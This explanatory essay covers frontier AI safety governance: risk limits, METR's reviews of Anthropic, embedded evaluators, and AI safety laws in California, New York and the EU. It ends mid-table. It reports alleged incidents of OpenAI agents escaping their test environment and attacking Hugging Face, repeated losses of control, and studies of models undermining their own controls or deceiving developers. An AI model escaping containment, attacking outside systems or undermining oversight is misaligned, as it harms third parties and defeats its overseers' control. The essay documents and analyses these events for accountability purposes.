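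In this method, analysts first list the ways an attack could happen. For each one, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from a success, then subtract the harm they would expect without AI. They link these inputs to test scores, so that a higher score implies a higher estimate. Finally, they adjust the estimate by a factor that depends on who has access to the model. The factor is 1 for a public service and less than 1 for restricted access. It may be more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can strip out its safeguards.

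In the invented example, the limit allowed a model to add 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. A model would therefore reach the capability threshold when it adds that much without safeguards. The company can also use the limit to calculate how good its safeguards must be. If a model adds one percentage point without safeguards, its filters must stop 90% of attackers, and if it adds ten, they must stop 99%. Current policies have no comparable way to show that a safeguard is strong enough for the danger.

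The company would still need a test that could detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* suggests a more practical approach for one case, a lone attacker who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that make such an attack very unlikely today, and proposes capability thresholds that would indicate when AI was eroding them. One barrier is discovering a virus that could cause an epidemic, and testing whether a model can help with that should be easier than measuring a tiny change in the chance of a whole attack. But the approach needs a separate analysis for every kind of attack, and the paper does not cover anthrax or state weapons programmes.

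Campos had suggested that a company could immediately convene a panel of risk managers, AI experts and forecasters. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that each of several governments steals a model with Level 3 safeguards, and the yearly chance that such a model contributes to a catastrophe. It would publish its methods and results, which would give the public estimates from people who do not profit from the model, though it would not settle what the risk is.

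### When five companies each add a little

A limit also has to specify whether it covers a company's marginal risk or its absolute risk, which is the total risk from its models regardless of what other companies do.

Suppose five companies sell similar models without filters, and a terrorist needs only one of them. With no such models on the market, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% a year. The first model raises it to 2%. Each of the other four adds only 0.1 percentage points, because most attackers already have what they need, so the total is 2.4%.

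Each of the five companies can now truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk only from 2.4% to 2.3%. These reductions add up to 0.5 percentage points, but together the companies have raised the risk by 2.3 points, so no company accounts for the remaining 1.8 points. If a regulator allowed each company a marginal risk of 0.1 points, all five would comply.

A company that wants to know how much its own withdrawal would reduce the risk is right to use the marginal figure. If its customers benefit greatly, a reduction of 0.1 points may not be worth the loss of those benefits. But the marginal figure shouldn't be used to judge whether the industry is safe enough, because it leaves out most of the risk that the companies have collectively added.

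Anthropic has a useful way of measuring the absolute risk. For each danger in its February Risk Report, it rated both the risk its own models added and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, each of the five companies would have to report 2.4% under the second measure. A company with good filters would get credit for them, even if they currently prevented few attacks because its rivals were careless.

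Marginal estimates can also leave out the ways a company makes its rivals more dangerous. Competitors can train their models on Claude's answers or work out Anthropic's methods, and Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Anthropic acknowledged these effects as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its low ratings. Its current policy defines marginal analysis relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of those risks may have been avoidable if Anthropic's own progress helped create them.

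Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and inform the board and the trust afterwards, but both bodies must explicitly approve it if marginal analysis plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed. The trust's financial independence makes the approval requirement a real check.

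However, the extra disclosures about competitors apply only if Anthropic determines that industry-wide risk is "high". In February it rated all four of its priority dangers as low or very low by both measures, and according to Mowshowitz the August ratings were still low. Anthropic does not quantify "high" or define a "major role". The executives who want to proceed will therefore have a lot of influence over whether these checks apply, which is a practical drawback of not stating how much risk is tolerable.

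### Who may accept a risk for everyone else

Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't state how much risk it will accept, it still sets a level implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can hardly examine that level.

Anthropic decides how much risk to accept by weighing costs against benefits. In February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and staying at the frontier let it do a lot of good, for example through safety research, advice to policymakers and discounts for nonprofits. It added that its case might have to rely more on these benefits if the risks rose. Anthropic could then cite the value of its own position to justify exposing other people to more danger. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the claimed benefits, but doubts that the company can judge them objectively.

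The best defence of letting companies decide how much risk to accept is that somebody has to, and they know their models better than anyone else. Caution also harms people, so a government would face the same dilemma. Anthropic worried that filters broad enough to stop novel biological weapons would also obstruct medical research, and it was unsure whether reducing that risk to a very low level would be worth the downsides for society.

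But knowing the most about a risk does not give a company the right to accept it on other people's behalf. A utility's engineers calculate how likely a reactor is to suffer core damage, but a public commission decides what likelihood is acceptable. Most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic have no financial stake in Anthropic and never agreed to the risk. Campos argues that people whose lives an activity endangers should at least know how large the risk is and why it is being taken.

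AI companies' own estimates of risk far exceed ordinary safety limits. Amodei has put the chance that AI leads to a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Even 10% spread over a century would be about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the loosest limit IAPS found for an event that kills 1,000 people. His estimate covers the whole industry and not just Anthropic, but a nuclear regulator would not license a reactor with that yearly chance of merely damaging its core.

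Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. IAPS similarly wanted a government agency or an industry body to define the limits on risk. Until one does, a company could publish a provisional limit for each danger, along with its range of estimates and whether it acts on the high or low end. The limit might well be wrong, but the people it affects could dispute it before the company relied on it.

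## Who checks the company's claims

Outsiders can dispute a company's estimate of risk only if they can see the evidence behind it, and the company holds most of that evidence. It writes the tests, runs them, judges the results and decides what to publish. It also stands to lose a lot of revenue if it finds a model too dangerous to sell. Critics conclude that nobody should have to take the company's word that a model is safe.

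Anthropic has some internal checks. Under its policy, it shares each complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches anonymously and to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. Having so many readers would make a deliberate falsehood hard to hide. Employees are less likely to catch a bias they share, and many own stock in the company. They can also all overlook the same mistake. For example, Anthropic left contractors without biological weapons filters for eleven months, though nobody there had a reason to do so.

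### Five questions about an outside check

Companies use the term "external review" for very different arrangements. Five questions help to grade them:

- Who chooses the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- What can the reviewer see?
- Who controls what the reviewer publishes?
- Can the reviewer stop anything?

The weakest check is an opinion on a published document, given by someone the company picked, pays and can silence. The strongest is an inspection by a body the company did not choose, which has full access, can publish its findings without the company's permission and can halt a project.

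Financial audit falls between the two. In the United States, a committee of a listed company's board chooses the auditor and the company pays. The auditor can inspect records, test the company's controls and issue an unfavourable opinion. It cannot close the business, but a listed company must file audited accounts. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms. Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts while earning more from its other work for Enron than from the audit.

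An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the first two questions matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for about half of the factories in their sample. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show which mattered most. It is also much easier to recheck smoke from a chimney than a judgement about AI risk.

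Recent proposals for auditing AI companies focus on auditors' access to information. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed that outsiders verify developers' safety claims using secure access to private information. They defined four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

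METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is narrower. It asks developers to let evaluators examine three matters:

- what went wrong with AI agents inside the company, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse problems
- whether those agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the company's research

METR's aim is to inform the public, and its proposal would not give the evaluator power to stop a developer.

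### What METR could see and say

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It gave METR the unredacted text again for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, and revised its own report during that review.

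The table applies the five questions to three later reviews.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 | Audit of a US listed company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | A committee of the board |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | The company |
| What the reviewer sees | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | The report alone | The private report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Accounts, records and controls |
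| Who controls publication | Anthropic could redact or veto | Anthropic could veto | Anthropic could redact, but METR could say so | The auditor writes its own opinion |
| Whether the reviewer can stop anything | No | No | No | No, but the company must file audited accounts |

In the May review, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five did not at first choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

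METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. It also saw the survey form, which other outsiders had not seen. The lowest chance employees could choose was "less than 50%", so Anthropic could not distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 1% from one who thought it was 45%. On the form, Anthropic told employees that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

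METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion anyway. This was partly because the model had by then been public for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it published a second version of the review that assumed the correction. That version dropped one significant criticism and one minor one but reached the same verdict. Anthropic did not use its power to redact or veto the review. In August, Anthropic reported on leading indicators of faster research, a kind of evidence METR had asked for, though it may have planned to anyway. The criticism came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since February.

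METR reviewed only one part of the February Risk Report, and not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. When it began work in March, the filters were still off for Anthropic's contractors. Even a careful reading of the weapons sections might not have revealed this, because Anthropic believed the filters were working. A reviewer with a contractor's account could have found out by asking a few questions the filters were supposed to block. Financial auditors likewise check a sample of transactions, because a company may sincerely believe its controls work when they don't.

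In October METR had only the report to work from, and Anthropic kept its veto. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR criticised the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak arguments in it, but has to assume that its facts are right.

### Most of the best evidence redacted

METR had far more access for the work it published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They saw data on training compute, unreleased models and staff numbers, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

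METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, but it could not describe some items clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

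Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since a public account of how it speeds up research could intensify the race that makes such research dangerous. But secrecy is a problem here because, as METR says, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could trust any competent reviewer to report evidence that clearly pointed one way, but when experts could interpret it differently, readers need to see it themselves or hear from more than one expert. Anthropic could show the same private data to a second group and ask it to reach its own conclusion before talking to METR. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

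People who read only the public version of the August Risk Report could not have known how close Anthropic privately thought it was to its automated research threshold. METR had read both versions and, despite the redactions, was able to warn the public that the July models might already have crossed it. The warning may have contributed to Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met the threshold, although the company had already told investors that it might soon do so.

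METR's terms had also improved since its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. In the pilot, the companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions.

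### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have let outsiders test their models for years, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. These tests show what a model can do, but not whether the company monitors it properly or describes its own evidence fairly. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months, can look into those questions too.

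Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman followed with a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work under these terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
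| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Known size and length | Six METR employees | Six people for four months from Apollo, and a six-week visit by Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR | A separate agreed scope for each group |
| Publication | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Each group publishes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
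| Power to stop a model | None | None |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR employees company equipment and workspace. With access this broad, an evaluator can investigate a problem that nobody expected when the work began. Under a narrow agreement, the company can refuse the investigation by saying it is out of scope.

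The four groups in OpenAI's programme use different methods, so they may notice different problems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI has also published rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme does not meet the promise, but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily.

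Within three weeks, Apollo Research and OpenAI were disputing the pilot's scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a plan to study whether models in training, in tests and in internal use try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI now took the scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that other researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

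Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the agreement, which is a good reason to publish such agreements. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, so people heard about the disagreement while there was still time to fix it. In METR's earlier pilot, a company could have left without the public knowing.

### When Anthropic has to allow a review

Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, or the trust that elects most of the board's directors can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. The trust can also request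 a review at any time.

When the policy requires a review, the terms are fairly strong. Anthropic selects the reviewer, but the trust has to approve the choice. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the redactions.

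However, the review normally comes after the decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, by which time the two executives have usually approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, but it does not promise this.

Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its automated research threshold did not by itself trigger a compulsory review. The review requirement applies to Risk Reports, and the next one is due by February 2027. Anthropic also based the announcement on its overall progress and on future models, so it could argue that no current model is "highly capable".

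That would be a strange result, because Anthropic wrote the threshold to define highly capable models. The policy's summary of what Anthropic will do at the threshold also lists external review, without mentioning redactions. But according to a footnote, the summary adds nothing to the commitments elsewhere in the policy, so the narrower rule probably applies. This makes little practical difference while METR is working inside Anthropic. But if the two fell out, Anthropic could publish its next report without a review unless the trust asked for one.

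### Can outsiders really check a frontier company?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The September essay responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the government and can order a bank to change its practices, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

Gyges' most serious complaint is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for his help in 2023, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed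 by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the foundation intended the money for METR, but concedes there is no proof.

These ties would worry a financial regulator, but Anthropic's rules for compulsory reviews would exclude only the closest of them and would allow friendships. METR's later conduct, however, counts against the claim that it cannot be independent. In November it contradicted Anthropic on the most commercially sensitive question in the August report, three days after the company had amended its prospectus. Its criticism in May was also blunt. But a reviewer can report its findings honestly and still depend on the company for access, and METR's account of its pilot suggests that this dependence has had some influence.

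Staffing is a more practical problem. METR had about 35 employees in September, by Gyges' count, while Anthropic has thousands. The November study took 2.5 people 11 weeks and covered one question at one company. More money would help, but it takes a long time to find people who understand frontier models well enough to review them and who don't already work for, or own part of, the companies that build them. A small team can still achieve a lot on a narrow task. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

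Giving outsiders access creates more ways for information to leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with code names for unreleased models and access limited to the researchers directly involved. Having reviewers work inside the company can be safer than sending them files, because the evidence stays on the company's equipment. The risk of leaks is a better reason for careful arrangements than for refusing audits, since AI companies already give thousands of employees and contractors access to their systems.

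The lack of an agreed standard is harder to fix. An accountant can check a company's books against rules that the company did not write. For AI risk, Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for external review and calls its own approach an experiment. METR has begun to use consistent labels in its reviews. A "significant" issue creates meaningful doubt about a claim, and a "critical" one means METR disagrees with the main conclusion. In May it found several significant issues and no critical ones. These labels help readers compare reviews, but different reviewers could still apply them differently. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

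Weak audits can also make people more confident than they should be. Suppose that one in five risk assessments contains a serious error, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. If a reviewer with deep access catches 70% of serious errors and finds none in an assessment, the chance that it contains one falls from 20% to about 7%. If a reviewer who sees only the report catches 10% of them and finds none, the chance falls only to about 18%. Both reviewers might publish the same conclusion, that they found no serious problems. A review therefore needs to state what the reviewer saw, what the company withheld and what nobody examined. METR generally does this well, but news reports about a review may mention only the verdict.

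These practices would also have trouble with a company that set out to deceive its reviewers, as METR acknowledged about its own methods in 2025. Brundage's highest level of assurance is meant for that case, but no AI company has yet accepted anything like it.

### Which objections an audit can answer

Outside review best answers the complaint that companies check their own claims. METR found a miscounted survey answer that no one else outside the company could have spotted, and said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said it had not. Reviewers who test safeguards directly could also catch failures the company has overlooked, such as the missing filters.

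Vague thresholds remain a problem, because an auditor has to interpret the same words as the company. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the July models partly because they applied different burdens of proof. Measurements can be imprecise even with access, and METR was still very uncertain about the size of the speedup after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. An auditor also has no more right than the company to decide how much risk the public should bear.

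Audits could make a pause easier to agree on, but only if companies are willing to stop and only their distrust of each other prevents it. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other had stopped training.

An auditor also cannot hold a company to a promise it has withdrawn. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. After February 2026, a reviewer comparing Anthropic's conduct with its policy would not count a failure to pause as a violation, because Anthropic had removed its promise to pause. Unless a law or contract prevents it, the company can also end the auditor's access or release the model despite an unfavourable review.

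## What legal backing adds and what it leaves open

By December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all enacted laws that build on companies' safety policies. A law can do three things with such a policy:

- It can make the company publish one.
- It can make the company follow what it published.
- It can set the level of safety the company has to reach, whatever its own policy promises.

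California and New York require companies to publish a policy and follow it, but let them decide most of its contents. The EU partly sets the level of safety.

### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same words. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's. She signed the final version in March 2026.

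| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for new models, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 | Presumed to be covered above 10^25 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Any company that offers such a model in the EU |
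| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
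| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | None | Yes, within the EU |

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use and the protection of model weights. But the company only has to describe its approach to each, so it could set a threshold that no model will reach for years and still comply. The law also requires a public report with each new model, protects certain employees who report dangers, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

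New York will have an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and charge developers for its costs. That office could make the duties more precise without waiting for the legislature. Illinois followed with a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

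The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", regardless of their own policies. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. GovAI notes that the code's safety chapter makes the Act's general requirements concrete. A company that signs the code must define tiers of risk and decide in advance what it will accept, with a safety margin. It may not proceed if the risk turns out to be unacceptable.

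The company still sets its own risk threshold, but it must send its framework and model reports to the Commission, which can disagree. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

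### Whether the law rewards a weaker policy

If the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write fewer of them, because a more careful company that makes more promises takes on more legal risk. If a policy contains ten precise promises and the company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one. With only two promises, the chance falls to about 10%.

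Anthropic and OpenAI have each put their legal obligations in a different document from their best-known policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, alongside its responsible scaling policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI published its own Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework separate.

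Anthropic has good reason to want flexibility, since it has had to correct its thresholds several times. But under this arrangement, a breach of its responsible scaling policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53, so California does not enforce everything in the policy.

SB 53 limits the problem in two ways. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This discourages companies from quietly weakening their frameworks, though a company could arguably release a model under the new terms before anyone outside had seen them. The law's ban on false statements also covers statements made outside the framework. If a company advertised a strict voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could still comply with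 both rules by promising little and being honest about it.

A minimum standard would remove most of the incentive to promise less, because no company could go below it. Without one, a state could still treat every published safety policy as part of the legal framework. Companies might respond by publishing less, so this would work better alongside a list of promises that every framework must contain.

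### The complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

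OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models with High cyber capability that could also act on their own for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so, although it had no definitive test. The complaint does not appear to have led to a penalty.

Vague wording can protect a company even when the law makes its policy binding. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and then relied on its own reading of it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks.

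A second complaint is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

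The legal document here is broader than the voluntary one, so a separate compliance text is not always weaker. It may be broader because its four categories match the EU code's. A missing tier is also much harder to excuse as a matter of wording.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over a different failure, as his office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It says that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

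The complaint's first page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under these laws, a court can order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The state will have to prove its allegations, and the case may take years. Still, a general law against misleading the public may enforce some voluntary promises better than SB 53, which was written for AI.

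SB 53 might not even have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under its definitions, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can also qualify if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but companies could dispute whether an incident meets that test. New York's 72-hour deadline will speed up reporting, but the state uses the same criteria, so companies often won't have to report at all. Under the EU code, companies have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is injured. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack.

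### A fine compared with a month's delay

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than compliance. Suppose that holding back its best new model for a month would cost Anthropic a tenth of a month's revenue, at the rate of its $17 billion third quarter. The tenth is an invented figure, but the result is not very sensitive to it:

$17 billion ÷ 3 × 0.1 = $567 million

Financially, the company would do better to release the model and pay California's fine, unless the state could prove at least 567 violations and win the maximum fine for each. Even a delay that cost only a thousandth of a month's revenue would cost $5.7 million, more than five times the maximum fine for one violation. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation changes this comparison little.

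The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, could be more than three times the cost of the delay. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. But the Act uses the previous year's revenue, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. The fine's effect also depends on how likely the company thinks it is. If Anthropic sees a one-in-four chance of having to pay $2 billion, the expected cost is about $510 million, slightly less than the cost of waiting.

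Beyond any fine, a proven violation would embarrass the company, could help people who sue over a later accident, and might expose a listed company such as Anthropic to claims that it had misled investors. These effects probably deter companies more than SB 53's fines do. But someone has to discover the violation and prove it, and vague promises make violations hard to prove.

### The fight over federal law

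Congress has neither set national rules for frontier developers nor stopped the states from making their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit can discourage legislators from passing them.

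The White House has also lobbied against bills before they pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill died in the Utah Senate after the administration sent a letter against it. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate.

The main federal proposal comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act.

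Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system that goes well beyond SB 53:

- A new official in the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- Large developers undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks.
- The largest developers also hire a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.
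- A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
- The Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days, renewable, on a final one.

The fines are also larger because they accumulate daily. An ordinary violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, about a twentieth of the cost of delay in the example above. Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost $300 million, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

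The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a loose safety standard. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that promises $100 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Few other industries would tolerate anything near that chance of such a disaster. A verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and both estimates would be uncertain.

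In exchange, the states would lose the power to impose their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. Supporters want one standard "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as a co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office put it. State rules have differed little so far because New York deliberately followed California. But companies would have to deal with any real differences, and a strong federal law would also protect people in states without their own.

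### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on several points.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Certify themselves |
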